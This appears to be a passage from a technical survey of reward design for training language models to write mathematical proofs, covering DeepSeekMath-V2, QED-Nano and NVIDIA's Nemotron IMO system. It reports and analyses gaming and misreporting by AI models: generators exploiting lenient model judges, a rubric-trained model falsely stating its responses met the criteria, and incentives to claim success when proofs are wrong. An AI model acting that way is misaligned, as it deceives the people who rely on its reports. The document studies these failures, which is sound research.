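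A generator with a wrong proof earns 0.24 by rating it as wrong and nothing by claiming success. With a half-right proof, an accurate score earns 0.12 more than claiming success. If the generator finds a fatal error in a draft, it can report the error for 0.24 or fix it for up to 1.00. The reward thus encourages it to check and repair the proof in its hidden reasoning before it writes the final response, although the formula does not score that reasoning directly.

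The weights also ensure that a generator would lose reward if it wrote obviously wrong proofs to make its self-assessments more accurate. A correct proof gets a reward of at least 0.76 however poor the self-analysis, while a half-right proof gets at most 0.62. A half-right proof gets at least 0.38, which is more than a wrong proof gets with a perfect self-analysis. This ordering holds as long as the self-assessment has less than a third of the total weight.

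*FABSVer* (2026) uses a similar reward for mathematical reasoning. A model earns 0.25 for a wrong solution if it correctly judges the solution to be wrong, and nothing if its judgement is also wrong.

### Where the self-assessment term can misfire

The rules for meta-verification make it easier to earn reward by claiming success than by admitting failure. A self-analysis that reports no errors gets full marks for its content, whereas one that reports an error has to name a real one. Suppose 40% of a generator's proofs are correct, but it cannot tell which, and its best guess at the error is right for half of the others. Always claiming success would earn it an average of 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096 from the self-assessment term, and always reporting an error would earn 0.24 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.072, so claiming success earns more even though most of the proofs are wrong. If the generator's guesses at the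 error were always right, reporting one would earn 0.144 and be the better choice. The reward therefore encourages admissions of failure only to the extent that the generator can locate its own mistakes.

GRPO can also give the self-assessment more influence than its weight of 0.24 would on its own. Suppose all four proofs in a group are wrong, but two of the self-analyses correctly rate their proof as wrong and the other two rate theirs as correct. If only the proofs counted, all four rewards would be 0 and the group would have no effect on training. With the self-assessment term, the rewards are 0.24, 0.24, 0 and 0, which become advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these advantages are as large as if two of the proofs had been perfect.

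That is useful for teaching self-assessment, since hard problems would otherwise contribute nothing. But one reward covers the whole response, so the update makes the two wrong proofs more likely along with their accurate self-analyses. A variant of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a general-purpose model, subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the standard deviation. In this example, it would shrink the advantages to 0.12 and −0.12.

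Shao and colleagues do not compare their generator with one trained without the self-assessment term, so their results show how well the whole system works but not how much this term contributes.

### Labelling proofs automatically

A verifier trained on earlier proofs may miss the subtler mistakes of a better generator, so DeepSeekMath-V2 alternated between training the two models. In each round, it trained the verifier first, then a generator that started as a copy of that verifier. The new proofs provided harder training material for the next verifier, but they first had to be labeled.

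At first, experts did the labelling with help from the verifier, which analysed each proof several times to point out possible errors. The team noticed that extra analyses made it more likely that at least one would catch a real error. It also noticed that checking a reported error is easier than finding one. A fully automatic procedure followed from these two observations:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
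2. Whenever an analysis reports an error, the model produces m meta-verifications of it. The analysis counts as valid if a majority confirm its findings.
3. The procedure looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis has found a real error, the proof gets 1. In all remaining cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

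Suppose there are eight analyses and k is 2. Five analyses find no errors, two give the proof 0 because it relies on a false lemma, and one gives it 0.5 for a missing case. If the meta-verifications confirm both complaints about the lemma, the proof gets 0. If they confirm only one, the proof goes to an expert or is dropped. If they reject all three complaints, it gets 1.

This procedure protects better against false alarms than against missed errors. A false alarm lowers a label only if it appears in several analyses and a majority vote upholds it each time. If every analysis misses an error, the proof enters the training data labeled as perfect, and the next verifier learns to accept the error.

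Running more analyses helps only if each one has a reasonable chance of finding the error. If the analyses are independent, all eight miss the error 17% of the time when each has a 20% chance of finding it, and 85% of the time when each has a 2% chance. Analyses by the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true miss rates may be higher.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels completely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no agreement rate. DeepSeekMath-V2's labels come from a single family of checkpoints, which makes shared mistakes more likely than in Proof-RM, where three different models produced the labels and people checked samples.

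### Searching for a proof

The finished model can use its self-assessments to improve a proof after training. In the simpler of two methods, it writes a proof and a self-analysis, then receives both back with a request to fix the problems it found. This repeats until the model gives its proof a perfect score or reaches a limit on attempts. The method helps with long proofs because each attempt is limited to 128,000 tokens, and the model sometimes finds an error but has no room left to correct it.

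The team tested this method on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, from which the IMO's problems are chosen. For each problem, it ran 32 separate chains, each with a first attempt and up to seven revisions. Average scores rose substantially as the limit on revisions increased. The proofs that the model itself scored highest also did much better than the average chain.

For the hardest problems, the team used a larger search:

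1. The model writes 64 proofs and checks each of them 64 times.
2. It keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, giving priority to analyses that report errors.
3. For each pair, it writes a new version of the proof that responds to the analysis, which yields 512 new proofs. These join the pool.
4. The process repeats for up to 16 rounds, or until one proof passes all 64 of its checks.

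One model writes, checks and revises all the proofs. The search takes a lot of compute. If every new proof gets 64 checks, one round of revisions requires 32,768 checks. But the search needs no answer key or marking scheme, so in principle it could run on an unsolved problem.

Requiring all 64 checks to pass makes sense when most checks would miss a subtle error. If each check has a 20% chance of finding the error, a flawed proof would almost never pass 64 independent checks. If the chance is only 2%, the proof would still pass about 27% of the time. The search makes accepting a flawed proof more likely because it produces hundreds of proofs and stops at the first that passes. *AdvancedMathBench* applies the same rule with eight checks instead of 64.

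### Results, and who graded them

Experts graded some of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, while its own verifier graded others.

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive with it on the advanced half | Experts |
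| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five fields | Its own verifier, majority of 8 analyses |
| IMO shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Scores rise with more revisions | Its own verifier, majority of 32 analyses |

The results on the three competitions come from the large search. Both olympiad scores are at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, the model solved 11 of the 12 problems completely and made minor errors on the other. The best human score that year was 90. DeepSeek's own experts graded the model's proofs, rather than the competitions' official graders, and all three competitions had already taken place when DeepSeek released the model. On IMO-ProofBench, DeepSeek's experts followed the published grading guidelines, but the scores for the other systems came from Luong and colleagues, so part of a small gap may be due to differences between graders.

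The in-house comparison is much weaker evidence. Its 91 problems are about as difficult as those in China's national high-school league, and each model wrote eight proofs per problem in single attempts. The judge was the final version of the verifier whose scores had been used to train DeepSeekMath-V2, but not GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeekMath-V2 could therefore have scored higher because it wrote better proofs, because it wrote in a way that this verifier overrates, or both. The shortlist results have the same weakness. The generator started from a copy of a verifier, so the two may miss the same errors, and a revision that only hides an error from the verifier would count as an improvement.

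Shao and colleagues answer this concern with the expert grades. Experts judged 20 of the 24 problems in the three competitions fully solved, and the proofs for all 20 passed all 64 checks. On the problems it did not fully solve, the model typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. The verifier therefore seems to have been a good guide to correctness on these problems, and a generator that had only learned to fool it could hardly have earned such grades.

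This reply is convincing for the competition results, but it does not validate the verifier's scores in general. For each problem, the experts saw only the highest-scoring proof from a search that had used thousands of checks. The in-house comparison depends on how often a majority of eight analyses wrongly accepts an ordinary first attempt, and the experts' grades provide little evidence about that. Having experts grade a sample of the in-house proofs, without knowing which model had written each one, would have settled the question.

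A related risk is that a verifier trained on its own system's output could become too lenient over time. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes this risk in a model that uses the same parameters to write and grade its responses to instruction-following tasks. Growing leniency could raise the model's rewards without improving its responses. Several measures helped, including replaying examples with known correct grades and taking several votes on each response.

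DeepSeekMath-V2 avoids the most direct form of this problem by training the verifier and generator in separate phases, so an update to the generator does not immediately change the verifier that scores it. But the separation is incomplete. From the second round on, each new verifier started from a checkpoint that combined the previous round's writing and checking skills, and in the last two rounds the system itself produced the verifier's new labels. Any leniency could therefore carry over between rounds. The quality checks on the labels were the main safeguard against this.

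Later systems have kept different parts of the method. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that its high-compute variant, Speciale, adopted the training data, the rewards and the cycle of self-assessment and revision. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) kept the search and most of the reward design but removed its self-assessment term. According to *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), QED-Nano, a far smaller model, learned from DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs before training on scores from grading rubrics.

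## QED-Nano: a separate marking scheme for every problem

Building DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier took expert scores and several rounds of training. It takes less work to use an existing model as the judge, without further training, and give it a marking scheme for each problem. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used this method in *QED-Nano* to train a generator with 4 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of DeepSeekMath-V2's size. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, Hugging Face, ETH Zurich and Project Numina, released the models, data and code. Hugging Face's *QED Math Environment* lets other developers use the same 0–7 grading in their training runs.

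### Writing the schemes

The problems came from the Art of Problem Solving forums and from collections of official competition solutions. Forum material is unreliable, so the team used a small model, GPT-5-Nano, to flag doubtful problem statements, disputed solutions and reference proofs with large gaps, then removed them. To keep later tests fair, the team also removed all problems from 2025 competitions and any problem whose text closely matched one in IMO-ProofBench or ProofBench. About 5,000 problems remained.

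Gemini 3 Pro then wrote a marking scheme for each problem, following the approach of Ma and colleagues. Each scheme lists checkpoints that earn points, claims that earn nothing, and flaws that lose points or cap the grade. Experts had found about 85% of the ProofBench schemes reasonable. Qu and colleagues don't report a similar review of their schemes. If the same percentage were reasonable, about 750 of their training problems would have a poor scheme.

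One of the sample schemes is for a problem about a sequence that starts at 1. Each later term is the number of divisors of the previous term plus a fixed whole number c. With c = 3, the sequence runs 1, 4, 6, 7, 5, 5, 5 and so on. The task is to prove that the sequence eventually becomes periodic for every c.

A number m has at most m/2 + 1 divisors, because every divisor except m itself is at most m/2. Each term is therefore at most c + 1 more than half the previous term, so no term exceeds 2c + 2. There are only finitely many possible values, so one of them must appear twice. Since each term determines the next, the sequence repeats from then on.

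The scheme gives 1 point for the inequality, 4 for showing that the terms stay bounded and 2 for deducing periodicity. Here is how it would grade four attempts:

| Attempt | Inequality | Boundedness | Periodicity | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the whole proof | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Proves the terms bounded, then merely asserts that they repeat | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Bounds each term by the previous one, then stops | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
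| Claims the terms are bounded because a number has fewer divisors than its size | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme lists the last claim as earning no points, because adding c at each step could still make the terms grow. A reward for complete proofs alone would give the last three attempts the same score. With the scheme's grades, GRPO gives the four attempts advantages of 1.26, 0.48, −0.29 and −1.45.

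Because GRPO's scores are relative, a single point can also have a large effect. The scheme awards its first point for stating the inequality. If one of 16 attempts does only that and the other 15 score 0, that attempt's advantage is 3.87, the same as a complete proof would have received in its place.

### Choosing a judge and running the training

Each training step used 64 problems with 16 attempts at each, so the judge had to grade 1,024 proofs. A slow judge would have delayed the whole run, so Qu and colleagues looked for a small model that graded almost as well as a large one.

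QED-Nano measures a judge's error in a way that fits GRPO. It subtracts the average grade of all solutions to the same problem from each solution's grade, once with the judge's grades and once with the reference grades, then averages the differences between the two results. A judge that grades every solution one point too high has an error of zero on this measure, and the extra point would not affect GRPO either.

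The first test used 438 solutions to 22 problems that people had graded for MathArena, a project that evaluates models on recent competitions. With the best instructions, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had an error of 1.21 points. The second test used 60 training problems and took Gemini 3 Pro's grades as the reference. GPT-OSS-20B had an error of 1.19, compared with 1.16 for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, so the team chose the smaller model. Giving the smaller model a reference solution as well as the marking scheme raised its error to 1.26. Ma and colleagues had found the same effect for most of their judges.

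On the first test, the judge graded best with a strict version of ProofGrader's instructions, which required it to follow the scheme. With a flexible version, which let it treat the scheme as advice, its error was 1.43. But Ma and colleagues found that o3 graded best with flexible instructions. A small judge may be better at checking listed steps than at deciding whether an unlisted argument works.

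The team also selected problems by difficulty. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking attempted each problem 128 times. The team dropped problems it solved at least 70% of the time or never solved, because attempts with similar scores provide little training signal for GRPO. The team tried 4, 8 and 16 attempts per problem during training and chose 16, which left only 2–3% of problems without a successful attempt.

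Every proof received one score for its reasoning, with no separate reward for individual steps. In the divisor example, the proof graded 5 gets a positive advantage, so training reinforces its unsupported last line along with the rest of the proof. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticizes single rubric scores for giving sound and unsound steps the same signal. It also argues that a model can raise its score with visible effort, such as rechecking its work, without improving the answer. It proposes attaching each criterion to the step it concerns.

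The run also left out GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. That gave the generator more freedom both to improve and to exploit the judge.

Responses were limited to 50,000 tokens, which is often too few for a small model on a hard problem. The final version of the training therefore used a method called the reasoning cache. The model works on the problem, a summary condenses its progress, and the model continues from the problem and the summary alone. Training used three such turns. In a single turn, the resulting model did about as well as one trained without the method, but it improved more with further turns.

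### What the reward added

Before reinforcement learning, the generator learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. The team had 7,500 of these but got better results from a filtered set of 4,300 correct ones, each for a different problem. The table shows average scores in percent after each stage. IMO-AnswerBench has olympiad-level problems with checkable final answers. The other two tests require proofs, which Gemini 3 Pro graded.

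| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With a search at test time | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |

Reinforcement learning added 11.6 points on ProofBench and 10.0 on IMO-AnswerBench, but it added 0.5 on IMO-ProofBench, well within the variation between runs. Nearly all of the single-attempt improvement on IMO-ProofBench came from imitating a much larger model.

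The paper does not explain this difference. The training may have suited ProofBench, whose marking schemes follow the same recipe as the training schemes, whereas IMO-ProofBench has its own guidelines. Alternatively, the model may already have learned from imitation most of what the reward could teach it for IMO-ProofBench. In earlier runs without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning raised scores on both proof tests.

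The gain on IMO-AnswerBench is the best evidence that the reward improved the model's mathematics, since it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of a proof. But some of the gain on every test could come from the model finishing more attempts, which a final-answer reward might also have taught. After imitation, the model often rambled for hundreds of thousands of tokens, especially when it was failing. Early in reinforcement learning, about 60% of its attempts hit the length limit, and training then shortened its responses.

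The trained generator also outscored its judge, GPT-OSS-20B. In single attempts, the judge gets 38.3% on IMO-ProofBench, 38.4% on ProofBench and 61.5% on IMO-AnswerBench. After imitation alone, the generator still scored lower than the judge on ProofBench and IMO-AnswerBench. A judge with a marking scheme can apparently train a model to write better proofs than the judge could, because the scheme supplies mathematics that the judge may lack.

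The scores in the last row come from a search in which the model writes a pool of proofs, merges random selections of them into new proofs over several rounds, and picks one through a knockout tournament. These scores are close to those of DeepSeekMath-V2 without a search, but each problem takes about 22 times as many tokens with the search as with a single attempt. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* counts 39 calls to the model in one search. The table has no result for the imitation-only model with this search, so it cannot show how much reinforcement learning contributed to the final scores.

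DeepSeekMath-V2's search method, which alternates between writing and checking, raised the IMO-ProofBench score to 54.0% but lowered the IMO-AnswerBench score from 66.3% to 58.3%. Its instructions are to reject solutions that skip details, but such solutions are often right on final-answer problems. The same search helped GPT-OSS-20B on IMO-AnswerBench, so the effect varies by model.

### Checking for reward hacking

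An experienced evaluator on the team compared Gemini 3 Pro's grades with their own on 14 problems, including all six from the 2025 IMO. For each problem, the evaluator read one proof from a single attempt and one from the DeepSeek-style search, 28 in total. Qu and colleagues report "no clear evidence of reward hacking". The two graders agreed on most problems, though Gemini sometimes graded slightly higher. For example, it gave 6 points to a proof that missed some of the solutions, while the evaluator gave it 4.

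Gemini 3 Pro and the evaluator had one large disagreement, over Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, where Gemini 3 Pro gave the proof 7 and the evaluator gave it 0. The problem is in geometry, and the search produced a proof that uses coordinates and pages of algebra. The proof sets D equal to an expression and later treats D² as equal to the same expression. Another formula is also wrong, and the proof skips long calculations with the remark that they are straightforward.

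The team does not consider this deliberate reward hacking, because other models often used similar approaches to the problem. But training favours whatever the judge overrates, regardless of intent, and that may include long calculations with skipped steps. The evaluator noticed that QED-Nano tends strongly towards heavy computation in geometry. Finding out whether the reward strengthened this tendency would require comparing proofs from before and after reinforcement learning, and checking how much the judge overrates the computational ones.

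Twenty-eight proofs are also too few to rule out a serious problem. One badly misgraded proof among 28 is compatible with a true rate of such errors as high as about 18%, even before accounting for the fact that the proofs come in pairs on the same problems. Not all the human grades are independent of the model's, because the evaluator trusted the model's verdict that one long coordinate proof was correct.

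The check also tested Gemini 3 Pro, whereas the training rewards came from GPT-OSS-20B. Using a different judge for the final evaluation gives some protection, since tricks that work only on GPT-OSS-20B would not raise the reported scores. But Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the training schemes and supplied the reference grades for one of the two tests used to choose the judge. If it penalizes some kind of gap too lightly, its schemes may reward proofs with that gap during training, and it may make the same mistake when grading the final evaluation.

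The evaluator found signs of such leniency in the ProofBench schemes, which an earlier Gemini model wrote. The scheme for Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO gives a point for restating the problem in terms of permutations. The evaluator thought this step too trivial to deserve a point, and MathArena's stricter scheme gives none for it.

Reward hacking has occurred in other training with rubrics. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly stated that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation was missing, and the judge could still score those responses highly. At one point in training, all eight responses in 41.2% of groups earned full credit, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished between them.

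### Rubric rewards outside mathematics

QED-Nano's marking schemes belong to a wider family of rewards for tasks that have no simple answer key. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions in medicine and science. For each question, another model wrote a list of criteria, usually from a reference answer. A question about treating a patient's acidosis, for example, has separate criteria for using the right formula, recommending a safe dose and explaining why the patient should at first get only part of the calculated amount. In the simplest version, a judge decides whether the response meets each criterion:

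reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

The researchers compared training methods on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that uses rubrics written by physicians. Training on a judge's plain 1–10 ratings led to a score of 23.9%, and training on ratings based on a comparison with a reference answer led to 31.7%. Rubrics that a model had written from reference answers led to 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% from rubrics written by people. In these rubric runs, the judge read the criteria and gave one overall rating, which worked better overall than adding up fixed weights.

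A fixed sum works especially badly for proofs. Suppose a proof has four equally weighted steps, and the first is false and the other three depend on it. If the judge checks each step in isolation, the formula still gives the proof 0.75. A medical answer that omits one of four useful points may deserve that score, but this proof fails to establish its conclusion. QED-Nano's schemes limit the problem with caps and zero-credit claims, so one flaw can cancel credit earned elsewhere. These rules work only if the judge notices the flaw and applies them, and Ospanov and colleagues found that judges often credit steps that depend on a false one.

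Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, give a mathematical reason for splitting a grade into criteria. Suppose the judge's errors on the criteria are independent, average zero and have the same variance τ², with each criterion scored from 0 to 1. Then

variance of the error in the reward = τ² ÷ M

M = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

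The scheme for the divisor problem splits its 7 points into parts worth 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1. M is therefore 49 ÷ 11, or about 4.5, and the typical error in the total is less than half the typical error on one criterion. The benefit is probably smaller in a real proof, because a judge that misreads a definition is likely to misgrade every step that uses it.

Bhattarai and colleagues wrote their rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B as in QED-Nano, received the relevant passage, while the model in training received only the question. Training raised the average score the judge gave an 8-billion-parameter model's responses to new questions from 26.1% to 71.7%. On four outside benchmarks with answer keys, the average gain was 5.1 points. This smaller gain does not prove that the model exploited the judge, because those benchmarks measure something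 different. But the 71.7% establishes little about how an expert would rate the responses, because the same judge scored both the training and the new questions, the researchers had not compared its scores with human grades, and they trained the model only once.

### Problems and proofs that a scheme cannot anticipate

A marking scheme breaks a known solution into steps. An open problem has no known solution, so whoever writes the scheme would have to guess the route, and a wrong guess could give a generator points for progress towards a dead end. Gunjal and colleagues measured a milder form of this problem in medicine. When the model writing the rubrics did not see reference answers, the trained model's score fell from 35.9% to 32.0%, hardly better than the score from training on ratings against a reference answer. DeepSeekMath-V2 avoids this difficulty by using a general rubric. QED-Nano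 is further restricted because it removes any problems that the original model never solved.

Valid proofs that take an unexpected route are hard to grade even when a solution is known. Some schemes allow for alternatives. One sample scheme, for a geometry problem, divides its 7 points separately for each of two approaches. If a proof takes a third approach, the judge has to work out which of its steps serve the same purpose as the listed ones.

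The strict instructions that performed best in the judge tests contradict themselves on valid proofs that use a different method. They tell the judge to award points by matching the proof's steps to the checkpoints, but also to "auto-penalize" a proof for omitting a step in the scheme. The flexible version tells the judge not to auto-penalize the omission if the step is unnecessary. Suppose three conventional proofs earn 7, 7 and 6, and an equally valid but unusual one earns 4 because it skips a listed step. GRPO gives the unusual proof an advantage of −1.63, which makes the model less likely to produce it again.

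QED-Nano can still produce unconventional proofs. On one inequality it used Lagrange multipliers, a calculus technique, where the official solution uses induction, and the human evaluator gave the proof 6 points. But the model tends to calculate its way through a problem instead of finding a structural insight early. Qu and colleagues suspect that current reinforcement learning encourages this. They did not train a second generator with the flexible instructions, so we don't know how strict marking affects the variety of the model's proofs.

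## Nemotron at the 2026 Olympiad: model graders and official graders

The only human check of QED-Nano's proofs was small and done by a member of the team that built it. An NVIDIA system had a more independent test in July 2026, when it entered the IMO and official graders marked its proofs. Moshkov and colleagues also report how two groups of models graded the same work, which shows how far the models' grades were from the official ones.

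The system combines three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's open model with 550 billion parameters: the original release, a version trained by imitation and a version trained with rewards. They write and judge proofs in ordinary language, without internet access or outside tools.

### Training on the proof's score alone

The imitation-trained version learned from 414,890 examples built around proofs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In 57% of the examples, the task was to check a proof rather than write one.

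The reward-trained version wrote 16 proofs for each of 9,597 problems. The team kept only problems that the original release had solved in one to three out of four attempts, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The reward largely follows DeepSeekMath-V2, except that the proof's score has a weight of 1 and the self-assessment a weight of 0. A wrong proof therefore gets no reward, even when the self-assessment correctly identifies it as wrong. Moshkov and colleagues do not explain this change or report a comparison with a version that kept the self-assessment term.

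Training no longer reinforces wrong proofs for having accurate self-assessments. The reward also takes less compute, since no meta-verifier has to check the self-assessments. But groups in which every proof is wrong no longer contribute to training. The team made such groups less common by choosing problems of medium difficulty, and replaced those that remained.

The model also loses an incentive to assess its own work honestly. Its instructions at the competition still included a request for a self-assessment and a warning that cheating would be penalized, but this stage of training had never applied such a penalty. This matters little within the full system, because a separate panel decides which proofs to accept, but it matters more to someone who downloads the reward-trained version and asks it for a single proof.

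### Choosing which proof to submit

The search uses the same cycle of writing, checking and revising as DeepSeekMath-V2's. For each problem, it works as follows:

1. Each version of the model writes 128 attempts, for a total of 384. Eight sets of instructions encourage different strategies, such as proving small lemmas first or looking for counterexamples.
2. The imitation-trained and reward-trained versions each judge every proof eight times, with scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 and no reference solution. This panel accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give it 1.
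3. If the panel accepts nothing, the system picks up to 16 of the highest-scoring proofs. Each version writes four revisions of each proof in response to the judges' criticisms. These 192 revisions go through the same checks, and the cycle can run for eight rounds in total.
4. Once the panel accepts a proof, the search ends after the current round, with at most one finalist from each version. All three versions then judge each finalist 16 times on the IMO's 0–7 scale. The system submits the proof with the highest average of these 48 grades.

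If no proof passes all 16 judgments in time, the system submits the one with the highest average score from the panel.

### The official result

The system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Its proofs of Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 earned full marks. Its proofs of Problems 3 and 6 earned one point each for partial progress, and without those two points it would have missed gold.

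During the competition, the system also estimated its own total score. For each problem, it took the highest average score that the panel had given any proof and converted it to the 7-point scale. At the deadline, the estimate was about 32. A separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the proofs afterwards and also gave them about 32. Moshkov and colleagues trace the entire excess over the official score to Problems 3 and 6. The other four proofs account for 28 points, so the models must have given these two a combined score of about 4, twice the official marks.

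The panel's acceptance rule matched the official grades more closely than its average scores did. The search on Problems 3 and 6 continued until the deadline, which happens only when no proof has passed all 16 judgments. The panel therefore accepted the four proofs that earned full marks but not the other two. Six proofs are a small sample, but they suggest that the models were better at recognizing a complete proof than at scoring an incomplete one.

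Moshkov and colleagues attribute the excess to "a shared blind spot in model-based verification". The models may have overlooked errors, but they may also have identified the proofs as incomplete and given too much credit for partial progress. vEnhance (2025), who graded in both years, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that official graders work from a marking scheme written before the exam. Neither group of models had this scheme. A score of 0.5 from the panel's judges became 3.5 points, whatever the official scheme would have awarded.

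The official scheme for Problem 3 did leave room for more partial credit. The IMO lists three of the six US contestants with 4 points on it, so the graders could have given Nemotron's proof a middle mark but judged that it fell short. Problem 6 is harder to interpret. When the team continued the search after the deadline, it produced a better proof in the eighth round, after almost eight and a half hours. Independent mathematicians gave this proof 4 points, which would bring the total to 33, but they also lacked the official scheme. If they had graded the original proofs of Problems 3 and 6 in the same way, their grades would have helped to distinguish errors that the model graders missed from partial credit that they gave generously.

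### When judges make the same mistakes

Two estimates of 32 support each other less if the judges behind them tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each accept 10% of flawed proofs. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of flawed proofs are accepted by both judges, and the judges agree on 82% of flawed proofs. If their mistakes are identical, 10% are accepted by both, and the judges agree on every flawed proof. A developer who chose a pair of judges by agreement rate alone would choose the second pair, which lets through ten times as many flawed proofs.

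The Nemotron panel made a mistake of this kind in tests on 30 other problems, 20 of them newly written. It accepted proofs for 25 of the problems. The jury gave 23 of these proofs full marks, one 6 points because of a minor formality, and one 0. The proof that scored 0 relied on a false claim about symmetry, and an explicit counterexample refutes the value it claims is optimal. The three Nemotron versions had each judged this proof eight times and given it full marks every time. The two post-trained versions started from the original release, so all three may share weaknesses.

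The jury caught this error, which suggests that judges from other companies can provide a useful second opinion. They did not help on the IMO's Problems 3 and 6, where the jury's grades were too high. The jury reports the lowest of its three grades, so all three judges must have overestimated these proofs.

A program that tests a proof's claims need not share these weaknesses. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches small and extreme cases for counterexamples to claimed bounds and checks algebra with a computer algebra package. Such a search might have exposed the false optimum that went unnoticed in all 24 judgments. But finding no counterexample does not show that a proof is valid, and many flawed steps contain no claim that a program can easily test.

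### How strict the panel has to be

Moshkov and colleagues compared acceptance rules on 300 proofs from the same 30 problems. They treated a proof as correct if the jury had given it 7 points. The table shows how often each rule accepted an incorrect proof and how often it rejected a correct one.

| Judges | Full marks needed | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
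| Original release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reward-trained | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Imitation-trained | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| All three versions | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

The competition system used the fourth rule, which rejects four out of five correct proofs. That would be too strict for an exam, but it makes sense in a search. A rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it if nothing better turns up, whereas a wrongly accepted proof ends the search on that problem. Allowing two dissenting judgments would have accepted about 27 more correct proofs from the set, but also about 28 more incorrect ones.

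The two trained versions work well together because they make different mistakes. When used alone, the imitation-trained version accepts eight incorrect proofs, and the reward-trained version rejects six of those. Adding the original release makes the panel reject two more correct proofs and no more incorrect ones.

The competition rule would make a poor reward for GRPO, because most correct proofs would get the same score as wrong ones.

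The 1.1% also depends on the jury being right. If the panel and the jury overlook the same error, the table counts that proof as correctly accepted. Human graders provide some independent support. The official graders confirmed all four accepted proofs at the IMO, and experts found 13 of 14 accepted proofs from an earlier experiment fully correct. The exception was a proof for a problem whose statement left out necessary assumptions. These results are encouraging, but 18 proofs are far too few to confirm an error rate near 1%.

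### What revision and variety added

Refinement raised scores substantially on the 30 test problems. The jury gave the proofs that the panel had accepted 91 of 210 points after the first round, 160 after the second, and 167 after the third. The total stayed at 167 for the remaining five rounds. The original release, working alone as both writer and judge, took eight rounds to go from 34 points to 145.

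If the search ends without an accepted proof for a problem, the system submits its best attempt. Counting those proofs, the full system scored 188 points, though it used more compute than the single versions. On their own, the reward-trained version scored 180, the imitation-trained version 165 and the original release 162. The reward-trained version's 18-point gain over the original release isn't a clean measure of how much the reward improved proof writing, because each version also judged its own proofs, and the reward-trained version may have scored higher partly because it was a stricter judge.

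A more controlled experiment compared ways to use a fixed number of tokens in the first round. With 128 attempts per problem from the reward-trained version, the top-ranked proofs were worth 135 points. Doubling the attempts raised this to 139. Using about the same number of tokens for 64 attempts by the imitation-trained version instead raised it to 159. Five problems had accepted proofs only from the imitation-trained version, and doubling the reward-trained version's attempts solved just one of them.

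Several more elaborate methods gave no overall improvement. In one, the system summarized lessons from all attempts at a problem and passed them on to later revisions. This method solved 42 of 51 hard problems in ten rounds of revision, compared with 44 for the ordinary method. Another merged four different proofs into each revision and solved 22 of 47 problems after one round, the same number as revising one proof at a time.

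### The cost of judging

The competition run generated about 2.31 billion tokens and took 4,800 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's GB200 chips, equivalent to running about 530 of them through both 4.5-hour sessions. The run had produced all six submitted proofs after 707 million tokens and 1,464 GPU-hours. More than half of the 2.31 billion tokens went to Problems 3 and 6, which together earned two points.

Judging probably used most of the tokens. In the first round, each problem gets 384 attempts, which require 6,144 judgments. Writing that many attempts took about 89 million tokens per problem on the test set, while the three IMO problems that needed only one round used 218 to 253 million tokens each, including judging. This comparison is rough because the problems differ.

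Judging on this scale would have required too much compute during training. Each batch contained 2,048 proofs, so 16 judgments per proof would have required 32,768 judgments per update. The training run used only 16 of its 272 computing nodes for judging.

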